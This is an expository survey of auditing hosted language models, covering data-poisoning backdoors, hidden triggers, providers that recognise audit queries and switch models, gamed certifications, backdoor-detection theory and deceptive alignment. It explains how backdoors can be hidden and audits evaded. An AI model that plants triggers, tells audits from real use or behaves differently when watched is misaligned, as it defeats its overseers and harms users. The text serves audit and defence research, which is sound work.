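### What poisoned labels cannot hide

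How well someone can hide a trigger condition depends on how they put it into the model. One common way is to *poison* the training data by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack tested was a denial of service, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears.

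Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this method cannot keep a trigger condition cryptographically secret from a white-box defender who has enough labelled triggers. A *backdoor* is the hidden behaviour together with the condition that sets it off. The theorem covers attacks in which training depends on the condition only through labels that mark whether each training input is a trigger.

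The proof rests on the fact that installing such a backdoor is itself a form of learning:

1. The attacker trains a model on labelled examples, and the backdoor then works on new inputs too.
2. Anyone can now use the model to classify inputs, by checking whether the backdoor goes off. The training has therefore learned the trigger condition from the labels.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a copy that is just as accurate.

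If a condition is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, an attacker can't install it by poisoning labels either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the text that the model receives, such as its hidden instructions, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the proof applies.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to output a fixed sentence whenever the input met a secret condition. The defender used the same number of labelled examples to train a copy of the same original model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

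In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy condition, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. Under a hard condition, whether a list was a trigger depended only on the remainder after dividing a sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, by 1,024. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are features of ordinary text. The table gives results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would achieve 50%.

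| Trigger condition | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new lists, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. This result shows only that ordinary training fails to learn the rule. Other methods might succeed, because a list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security.

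The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. This is a large assumption for an equality audit, because one trigger is enough to prove that the box differs from the reference. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger condition from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The result helps once a trigger has been found and the defender wants to block all the other inputs that would set off the same behaviour.

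A further experiment indicates how hard the first step can be. The backdoor went off only if a text contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Given correct labels, the defender needed either about as many examples as the attacker or roughly three times as many. Kaneko then had the defender find likely triggers with Piccolo, an existing white-box method. This made no difference with one or two strings, but with three to eight the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

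Repeating the attacker's training may also take a lot of compute. If someone poisoned a large model's pretraining data, the procedure in the proof would require retraining the model from scratch. Kaneko's defenders only had to fine-tune an existing model, which takes much less compute.

The theorem does not cover backdoors installed in other ways, such as changing the weights directly or tampering with the randomness used in training. It also does not cover a service that checks for triggers outside the model. A dishonest provider could do any of these because it controls the whole system. Kaneko's result is therefore more relevant to outsiders who can only secretly add examples to someone else's training data. If they poisoned the data before the auditor's reference was trained on it, the reference has the backdoor too, so an equality test cannot reveal it.

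### What prior knowledge buys

If the box and the reference are deterministic, an auditor who can list N candidate triggers can use N queries to find out whether any of them works, because each query either reveals a deviation or rules out one candidate. A list of 10,000 suspicious phrases, each in a fixed prompt, takes 10,000 queries, even if there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible prompts. If the answers are random and a trigger works only half the time, trying each candidate five times gives a 97% chance of seeing that trigger work at least once.

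The list is useful even if it is incomplete. Suppose an auditor thinks that a box has a 10% chance of containing a trigger, and that the list would include such a trigger 80% of the time. If the auditor tests all 10,000 candidates and finds no trigger, the chance that the box contains one falls to about 2%. If the auditor had instead sent 10,000 random queries and found nothing, the chance would still be 9.9% for a trigger that appears in one in a million inputs.

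The number of candidates grows quickly when triggers combine several words. A list of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Knowing how the trigger works can shorten the search again. If the trigger works wherever its words appear in a prompt, as in Kaneko's experiment with k strings, the auditor can put many candidates into one prompt. Then 100 prompts of 100 words each cover every single-word trigger on the list, and a prompt long enough for all 10,000 words would cover every combination. But an attacker who expected this test could design a trigger that doesn't work in such an odd prompt.

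More generally, Kaur shows that the strength of the evidence from a failed attempt depends on how much more often the attempt would have succeeded against an unsafe model than a safe one. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 random prompts, and a safe model does so half as often, testers would need about 4,400 harmless answers to random prompts to get as much evidence.

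These success rates are illustrative. A real team would have to measure its own, for example on models in which someone else had planted triggers. If those triggers were easy to find, the measured rate would be too high for well-hidden ones, and the team's failure to find any would seem like stronger evidence of their absence than it is. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that triggers can be hidden so well that any efficient team limited to sending queries has a success rate close to zero. Such a team's failure is almost no evidence that triggers of this kind are absent.

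## Does the guarantee hold when the box does not treat every query alike?

The guarantee covers only requests that the box handles the same way it handles the auditor's. Every bound so far assumes that one fixed f answers all queries, so that the answer, or its probability distribution, depends only on the input. In a real service, the answer may also depend on when the request arrives, which server handles it and who sent it. A provider that can recognise the auditor can pass any equality test while giving every customer answers from a different model.

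The earlier theorems still apply if an input includes everything that affects the answer. An input is then a pair (x, c), where x is the text and c is the context, such as the date, the account and the server. The box is a fixed function of this pair, but the auditor has to sample contexts as well as texts. An auditor who sends every query from one account on one afternoon gives all other contexts a probability of zero. The transfer rule then sets no limit on the users' mismatch rate, unless the auditor knows that the context makes no difference.

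### One name, several systems

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people choose between two answers. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. That version reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different one. LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports. The released version later ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Collecting more votes would only have given users a more precise score for a model they could not get.

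A hosted model can also change after the test. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's public name stands for a whole configuration, including weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and hardware. Providers change these parts without changing the name, and may serve different versions to different regions or account types. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days but kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

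OpenAI attaches a fingerprint to its answers that is supposed to identify the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including those that specify a dated version, was stable enough for an audit to rely on.

Two routes to the same model can behave differently even in the same week. *The name is not the model* tested Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview by sending 100 harmful requests through two routes. Eleven graders judged the model's behaviour harmful on 57% of the requests by one route and on 12% by the other. The gap remained when both routes reported the same version string.

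An auditor can allow for changes over time by sending queries at random moments, in proportion to traffic. If no query finds a mismatch, the result limits the average mismatch rate over the whole period. A change that lasts four days covers about 1.1% of a year, so if traffic is steady, 300 queries spread over the year have a 96% chance of including at least one from those days. That query reveals the change only if the change affected its answer. Passing the test also gives no guarantee about the next update.

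### When part of the traffic goes to another model

A provider can save money by sending a random share λ of requests to a cheaper model R and the rest to the advertised model P. Its answers then have the distribution

Q = (1 − λ)P + λR.

Since Q − P = λ(R − P), every difference in probability shrinks to λ times its size. The number of extra answers the auditor needs depends on the test.

Suppose the auditor gives each answer a score and compares the average score with the reference's. Let Δ be the difference between the two models' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of individual scores. With m answers, the average has a random error of about σ/√m, while the substitute shifts it by only λΔ. For the shift to stand out, m must be of order

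σ²/(λΔ)²,

so halving λ quadruples the number of answers needed.

The test can need fewer answers if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives. Suppose it does so with probability q. Each answer from the service then reveals the substitute with probability λq. This is the basic test with ε = λq, so ln(1/η)/(λq) answers are enough, where η is the acceptable chance of missing the substitute. Halving λ now only doubles the number of answers needed.

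The advantage can disappear if the reference sometimes gives such answers too. If it does so at rate a, the auditor has to distinguish a rate of a from a rate of a + λ(q − a), which requires a tolerant test. The number of queries needed still grows roughly as 1/λ while λq is much larger than a, but it grows as 1/λ² once λq is much smaller than a.

The table shows approximately how many answers a test needs to detect the substitute 95% of the time with at most 5% false alarms. The numbers apply when Δ equals σ and the substitute gives a tell 10% of the time.

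| Share sent to the substitute | Comparing averages | Tells that the reference never gives | Tells that the reference gives 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 30 | 60 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 300 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 108,000 | 2,996 | 138,000 |

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, uses both kinds of test. It asks a service for random numbers or strings, then scores each answer with a classifier trained on the reference and a library of possible substitutes. A high score means that the answer is unlikely to have come from the reference. IRIS averages the scores to detect complete substitution. For partial substitution, it counts the answers that score above a threshold and estimates the share as

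λ ≈ (observed rate of tells − a)/(q − a).

Suppose the reference gives tells 1% of the time, a known substitute 41% and the service 13%. The estimate of λ is then 12/40, or 30%. If the substitute is outside the library, its rate of tells, q, is unknown but cannot exceed 1, so the same data show only that λ is at least about 12%, before allowing for sampling error.

IRIS also uses trial answers to set the number of queries before the audit starts. On commercial models, it detected a 30% share an average of 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That detection rate covers only pairs of models whose random strings differ enough for the test to work. For substitutes in the library, IRIS estimated the share to within four percentage points. In a live audit, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. The paper attributes this to differences in numerical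 precision and low-level software, so a flag does not by itself show that a provider used another model's weights.

Cai and colleagues studied providers that substitute models at random and providers that lower precision. When a provider substitutes the model on only a small share of queries, the text gives little evidence of it, which they treat as a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead.

Deviations can also cluster. Suppose one server in 20 is faulty and each request goes to a random server. The average over all requests changes only slightly, but a program that calls the model 50 times during one task reaches the faulty server at least once with 92% probability. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, therefore report two measures:

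- Average fidelity loss compares how often the service gives each kind of answer to a fixed prompt with the reference's probabilities. It subtracts the difference expected from chance alone.
- Extreme fidelity loss comes from texts of 500 tokens. For each text, the auditor calculates how surprising the tokens are to the reference, relative to what it would expect from its own writing, and then looks at the texts with the largest deviations.

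Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to DeepSeek models, using 20 long texts for each. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests longer command-line tasks, pronounced extreme losses coincided with a pass rate that fell as tasks required more output from the model. Seven routes are too few to establish that the losses caused the failures.

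Ventor-QTest needs token probabilities from the reference model but only text from the service. Wu and colleagues say that the test cannot guarantee detection if the provider can perfectly distinguish audit queries from other queries. For example, a provider that knows the list of audit questions could send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the list secret only delays this, because the provider sees the questions once the auditor uses them.

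### A box that reacts to earlier queries

*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) introduced a property-testing model in which an adversary watches the test and can erase up to t of the function's values after each answer. A stronger adversary can replace them with false values. Both adversaries know the function, the tester's program and all past queries, but not the tester's future random choices. One motivating example is a fraud suspect who must hand over subpoenaed records but can then destroy related ones.

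This adversary can exploit predictable queries. In the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, the first two queries determine the third, so the adversary can erase the third value before the tester queries it. Kalemaj and colleagues avoid this by querying a larger pool of random inputs and then a combination of a random subset of them. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of queries for this approach to order 1/ε + log t. But no number of queries is enough to test whether a list of numbers is in order, even if the adversary erases only one value per query. In the hardest lists, each number is out of order with only one other, and the adversary erases that other number as soon as the tester queries the first.

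Testing equality with a reference is much safer, because earlier queries give no clue to later ones. It amounts to testing whether the difference between f and g is zero everywhere. Kelman, Meir and colleagues (2025) note in *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* that order 1/ε queries are still enough for this, even if the adversary saves its changes for later.

The reason is that random queries rarely land on altered values. Before query number i, the adversary has changed at most (i − 1)t values, so a random query among N inputs lands on one of them with probability at most (i − 1)t/N. Over k queries, the chance of ever seeing a changed value is at most

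tk(k − 1)/(2N).

An adversary that changes a million values after each query has at most about a 4 in 10¹³⁸ chance of affecting a test that makes 2,996 queries from 10¹⁵⁰ equally likely prompts. For 256 queries from Feng and Stiller's 4,096 prompts, the bound exceeds 1 even if the adversary changes only one value after each query, so it guarantees nothing. If some prompts are more likely than others, the probability of the most likely one replaces 1/N in the bound, so an auditor who keeps reusing a few prompts loses the guarantee.

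The auditor also needs enough randomness. If a tester makes all its choices with r random bits, an adversary that erases t values per query can hide all but about r/log₂(t + 1) of the answers (Kelman, Linder and Raskhodnikova, 2024, *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing*). For example, picking one of 1,024 published question lists takes ten random bits. If the adversary erases one value per query, the auditor gets only about ten useful answers before the adversary works out which list the auditor picked.

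These results all require the adversary to answer each query before changing anything. Otherwise, as Kalemaj and colleagues point out, the tester would see only erased values. A provider need not follow this rule. If it recognises the auditor's account, it can read each query before choosing which model answers it. It can give the auditor g's answers and everyone else different ones, so the box passes every equality test even if its mismatch rate among users is 100%.

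### How much recognising the auditor can hide

The possible damage depends on how well the provider can distinguish audit queries from user requests. The provider could use any rule that classifies a request as an audit query or a user request based on everything the provider can see about it, including the account, the time and earlier requests. The rule's *advantage* is how often it labels audit queries as audits minus how often it mislabels user requests as audits. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect rule has an advantage of 1.

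If no rule has an advantage greater than α, the mismatch rates on audit queries and user requests differ by at most α. The proof uses the box to build a rule that guesses "user" when the box's answer differs from g's and "audit" when the two match. On both audit queries and user requests, this rule guesses "user" exactly as often as the box's answer differs from g's. Its advantage is therefore the difference between the two mismatch rates, which is at most α by assumption.

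Applying the rule only requires running f and g, so the rule is practical whenever they are. The auditor can therefore ignore rules that would take too much computing time to use.

The limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. A provider whose rule has advantage α can send every request the rule labels "user" to another model. If that model's answers always differ from g's, the two mismatch rates differ by exactly α.

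If α is 1%, the 0.03% limit from 10,000 matching queries rises to 1.03% for users. More queries can reduce the 0.03% but not the 1%. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 distinguished traditional tests from real use with an advantage of at least 93 percentage points, which would leave almost no guarantee. Its advantage was only 0.3 points when the tests replayed real conversations, but a provider may have a better way to tell tests from real use, especially if it can see which account sent each request.

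An auditor can rarely establish an upper limit on α, because testing some rules doesn't show that no better rule exists. Ordinary prompts, like those in the rank-based uniformity test, remove clues from the text but not from the account or the timing. Spreading queries over many accounts also helps, because it makes them harder to link to one sender. If each query alone gives the provider an advantage of 0.1%, 1,000 independent queries that it knows came from one sender can give it up to 63%.

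*Trust from afar*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how many queries it takes to expose altered versions of GPT-2, including fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored models and one that adapted to the queries. The choice of queries mattered more than the type of alteration. A version that switched models could pass tests made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed query exposed it.

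The backdoored model passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single "trigger-aware" probe, meaning a query chosen with the trigger in mind, exposed it. Srivastava's probes, by contrast, read the model's internal computation. An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger still has to search for it. The switching version was also easy to expose, but only because it detected a narrow kind of test. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching, and proposes adding cryptographic proofs.

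### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs can ensure that the same model answers the auditor and the customers. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a string computed from the model and some random data. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the provider cannot later pass it off as a commitment to a different one.
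2. The auditor tests the model, and the provider proves that the results come from the committed model.
3. In use, the provider sends each customer an answer with a proof that the same model produced it.

These are *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, here the model's weights. Recognising the auditor no longer helps the provider, who cannproduce a valid proof for an answer from any model other than the committed one. If the auditor also confirms that the commitment is to g, every proven answer comes from g. If the committed model stays secret, the proofs show only that the auditor and the customers received answers from the same model.

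A proof covers only what the commitment includes. If the commitment includes only the weights, the provider can still change the model's hidden instructions or filters. When a model picks tokens at random, the proof must also cover the random numbers. Otherwise the provider could run the model repeatedly and send whichever answer it prefers.

The main obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that took 88.3 seconds to prove one prediction by an image model with 15 million parameters. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) left language models to future work. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, zkLLM was the first system to prove answers from a language model with 13 billion parameters. But *zkComposer* (2026), which divides the proof into parts to speed it up, reports that proofs still take substantial time in real use.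 *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judges the extra work too large for routine use with large language models.

Proving only a random sample of answers would take less computation than proving them all. The provider would sign every answer, and customers would later pick at random which ones it must prove. A refusal would count as a failure. The provider could not treat the sampled requests differently, because it would not know which they were when it answered. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 proofs would reveal this with 95% probability, however many answers the service had given.

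Trusted hardware is a more practical option today. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read or change. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program and model it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes earlier work that ran safety tests this way, so outsiders could check which model the tests used and that nobody had altered the results. An attested test identifies only the model that was tested, so customers need the same evidence for the service they use. They also have to trust the hardware's design and manufacturer, and providers have to adopt the hardware.

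### Certified models that fail in use

Even with valid proofs, a provider that sees the audit data before committing can build a model to pass that particular audit. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to deny most claims but has to pass an accuracy test. The insurer trains a decision tree on the audit cases with their correct answers, plus slightly altered copies of each case labelled "deny". The tree gets every audit case right and denies nearly all other claims. The proofs are valid because the insurer trained the tree by the approved method and uses the same tree for the audit and for customers.

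In experiments with this kind of attack, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. An auditor can't reliably detect the attack by checking whether the training data resembles the audit data, since the provider can add more copies of the audit cases. Luck and colleagues also show how to defeat certificates of fairness and privacy. Of the nine published schemes they examined, three were vulnerable and another three would be if the auditor used public data.

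Their remedy is for the provider to commit to the model first, and for the auditor to then test it on new data that is independent of the model and its training data. The auditor can't safely reuse data that the provider saw in an earlier audit. Equality tests need the same order, because a provider that knew all 10,000 test inputs in advance could commit to a model that agrees with g on those inputs and nowhere else.

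Once the provider has committed to a model, a tester who sends it fresh queries and finds no mismatches can bound its mismatch rate on the test distribution. Proofs that customers' answers came from the committed model then rule out a switch to another one. But the committed model may still have a backdoor, in which case a customer whose request contains the trigger gets a harmful answer with a valid proof that it came from the certified model.

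## What can be done when queries cannot settle the matter?

A defender who cannot rule out hidden triggers can still limit the harm they do. The defender can check each request as it arrives and block suspected triggers, or work out the answer to a request from the model's answers to other, random inputs, so that a trigger has no effect. Researchers have proved that both methods work for restricted classes of functions, but nobody has shown that language models belong to such a class. Auditors have therefore also asked to see models' internals and developers' private records.

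A defender who has a copy of the reference g can easily catch triggers while f is in use by running g on every request and comparing its answers with f's. But that defender could use g's answers and would not need f. The two methods are for people who have no reference to run, such as a bank that buys its only model from an outside developer.

### A game about catching triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection at the moment of use as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game returns 0 or 1 and belongs to a class C that both players know.

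1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an honest function g from C.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f from C. It must differ from g on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives g with a fresh random input or f with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

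The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs from D, but never sees the other function.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose g before seeing it. Otherwise, the attacker could win even with a very simple class. Suppose C contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one of N equally likely inputs. An attacker who knew x* in advance could in effect remove a backdoor from g instead of adding one, by choosing a g that returns 1 on x* and an f that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or g, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

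When the attacker has to choose g first, the defender can win this game almost every time by rejecting whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. A random trigger almost certainly falls where g returns 0, so f has to return 1 there. The same rule works if g always returns 0. Proving that a function in this class never returns 1 takes N queries, but the defender can catch the trigger in use by checking the function's output on that one request.

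### A vote among many predictions

For other classes, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Guessing wins half the time, so neither bound matters once it falls below 1/2. The defender is therefore likely to win when ε is small compared with 1/d.

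The winning method predicts what an honest function would answer:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the given function's answers.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer to the suspect input.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples, and reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

If the function has a backdoor, each set of examples has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and g differ. The other sets are exactly what g would have produced, so predictions made from them are predictions of g's answer. The vote prevents the few sets that do include such an input from deciding the outcome.

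Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. Each set then has 200,000 examples, and a general prediction method from learning theory errs on at most 0.05% of inputs. With 2,764 votes, the chance that spoiled sets change the result is below one in a million. The defender wrongly rejects an ordinary request at most 0.1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 0.2% of the time, so its chance of winning is at least 99.8%. No method could guarantee more than 99.995%. If ε were one in 1,000 instead, 15dε would be 1.5, and the theorem would guarantee no better than a coin flip.

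An auditor could combine random queries, which easily find common deviations but miss rare ones, with the vote, which works best when deviations are rare. If the auditor can run g during the audit, about 3 million random queries with no mismatch show with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million. The vote can then guard against triggers after the audit, when g is no longer available. The vote uses only the function's answers, so a customer could in principle run it through an ordinary interface.

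Collecting the examples for this method would take about 550 million queries in this case. The method could also wrongly block up to 10,000 requests a day on a service that receives ten million. The general prediction method takes exponential time, although Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions with an efficient learning method also has an efficient defence.

The bound is also weak for large neural networks. Since one neuron can respond to only one chosen input, a network with a million hidden neurons can produce any pattern of answers on a million inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore at least a million, and the theorem beats a coin flip only if ε is below one in 30 million.

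The guarantee also holds only on average over random triggers, so an attacker who can choose the trigger could look for one of the few inputs on which the vote gives the wrong output.

### Circuits and decision trees

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove this for circuits, which are networks of basic logical operations. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so knowing only that f is a neural network does not help.

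In the proof, g is a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored f contains a "punctured" key, which computes g's answers everywhere except on x*. For x*, f stores the opposite of g's answer. The attacker then obfuscates both programs, which means scrambling them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs that give the same answers. The obfuscation hides that f treats x* specially. The punctured key reveals nothing about g's answer on x*, so the defender can't tell that the stored answer is wrong.

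Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction. But a dishonest developer doesn't have to rely on ordinary training.

Decision trees, by contrast, have a defence that is much faster than learning. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves (the points where it gives its answer) and all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the different bits the tree reads before answering and rejects the input if there are 17 or more. Fewer than one random input in 100,000 reaches any particular leaf that deep, so across all the leaves the rule rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary requests.

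The rule catches triggers because a very rare deviation requires a deep leaf. If g reads a bits on x* and f reads b, the two trees differ on every input that matches x* in those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, so if ε is below one in 10 billion, a + b must be at least 34. For at least 99% of random triggers, g reads at most 16 bits, so f must read at least 18, and the defender rejects.

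This defence examines how the function computes its answer, without running it on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and hope to find more of them, but the obvious extensions can fail. For a formula built from ANDs and ORs, a defender might look for steps that receive an unusual combination of values. Their paper gives a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which each possible combination occurs at every step on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger produces no unusual combination for the defender to find.

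Their interest in backdoors comes partly from *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate during training and to stop when it notices training is over. The theorem does not cover this case, because nobody would have picked the trigger, noticing the end of training, at random. They think mechanistic defences might carry over to this case better than learning-based ones, because a similar learning process would have created the problem.

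### Correcting answers without finding the trigger

A defender may not need to know whether an input is a trigger if there is another way to compute the right answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, which works like arithmetic on a clock with n hours. P gives wrong results on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

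1. x + u;
2. y − u;
3. the sum of the first two results.

The two shifts cancel, so if P is right all three times, the final result is x + y. There is about a 39% chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong, so a single run is less reliable than querying P directly. But querying P again on the same sum repeats any error, while each new run uses a new u, so the defender can repeat the procedure and take the most common result. The chance that fewer than half the runs are right is about 1% with 101 runs and about three in 100,000 with 301.

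It matters that the errors are scattered at random. Someone could make P wrong whenever the first number is 7, which affects only one input in n. Every run for 7 + y would then start with a wrong result, and repeating the run would not help.

Linear Boolean functions allow a correction that works however the errors are placed. To find the answer on an input x, the defender picks a random input r and forms a second input by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The defender then queries f on r and on the second input and adds the two answers, counting 1 + 1 as 0. For a linear function, the sum is its answer on x.

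Each of the two queries, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, no matter what x is. If f differs from a linear function g on a fraction μ of inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2μ, even when x is a trigger. Random queries cannot rule out that f differs from g on a single 100-bit input, but even on that input the method gives g's answer, except with probability 2 in 2¹⁰⁰.

### What researchers have proved about removing backdoors

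Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to machine-learning models. In their example, a tax agency buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the developer has hidden a backdoor in it. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs without first finding them. The earlier proof that some backdoors are undetectable does not rule out this kind of defence.

The defence requires, first, that the model f be accurate on average, which the agency can check on random examples with known answers. Second, the correct answers must be close to a function of a known, simple type, and the agency must know how the inputs are distributed. The proofs mostly assume uniform inputs. A dishonest developer cannot break the second condition, because it does not depend on the model. The defence counts as secure if its output is almost the same as that of a clean model chosen independently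 of f.

| Type of function the correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | What it takes | How much errors can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy function of n bits | A whole clean model | Queries and labelled examples | Very little, with enough examples |
| Linear function of n real numbers | One corrected answer | Queries, in a number that does not depend on n | By a factor of order n |
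| The same, with harmless random noise | One corrected answer, right on average | Queries and labelled examples | By a factor of order n^0.9 |
| Polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One corrected answer | Queries, in a number proportional to d | By a factor of up to order (nd²)ᵈ |

A *parity* is a linear Boolean function, and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is large. A backdoor on few inputs can change each weight only slightly, so f has large weights on the same parities as the correct function. The defender finds these parities by querying f, then measures their weights again on fresh labelled examples. The result depends on f only through the list of parities, which the backdoor could not change.

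Decision trees that read at most log₂ n bits qualify, and this method is faster for them than any known way of learning a clean model from random examples. But the theorem requires f to be very accurate. For trees that read at most ten of 1,024 bits, f can be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million, and confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 113 million random examples without an error.

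Flipping bits does not work for real-valued inputs, and adding a random shift could push an input outside the allowed range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick random points on a line through the suspect input, so that each point alone is uniformly distributed. They query f at those points, extrapolate to the suspect input, and take the median of the results over many lines. Extrapolation can greatly magnify small errors at the chosen points. For a polynomial of degree 2 in ten variables, the growth factor is about 1,600, ignoring constants.

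Nobody has shown that a language model's task has this kind of structure. x + y can be computed from the answers to other, random sums, but no known rule derives the right reply to a medical question from replies to random prompts. Prompts are not uniformly distributed either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data.

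They also show that some structure is necessary. If the correct answers are random and unrelated, querying f on some inputs reveals nothing about the rest, and the defender might as well collect labelled examples and train a new model. If the input distribution can be anything, queries save at most a modest amount of data compared with learning from scratch.

Randomised smoothing, which queries slightly altered versions of the input and takes a vote, can protect an honest developer's model against small malicious changes to its input. But a dishonest developer can defeat it by corrupting the answers to every input near the trigger, with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Rephrasing a prompt several ways and taking the most common answer would have the same weakness if the developer had made all the rephrasings triggers.

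### The case for looking inside

By early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models had, as far as the public knew, relied on queries and limited documentation. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that such access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses had missed backdoors and other unusual failures. Queries also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so an auditor who sees only safe answers doesn't know whether the model is safe or a filter is catching its unsafe answers.

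White-box access allows several further kinds of test:

- The auditor can use gradients, which show how small changes to the input or to internal values would affect the answer, to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such searches on open models and reusing the results.
- The auditor can alter the model's internal values directly, which can expose failures that are hard to reach by changing the text.
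- The auditor can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.
- The auditor can study what information the model represents internally.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries can find examples of this, but failing to find any doesn't rule it out. If the model's internal values contained no trace of the user's politics, the model could not adjust its answers to suit those politics. In practice, an auditor can show only that particular tools found no trace, which is weaker evidence.

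"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things.

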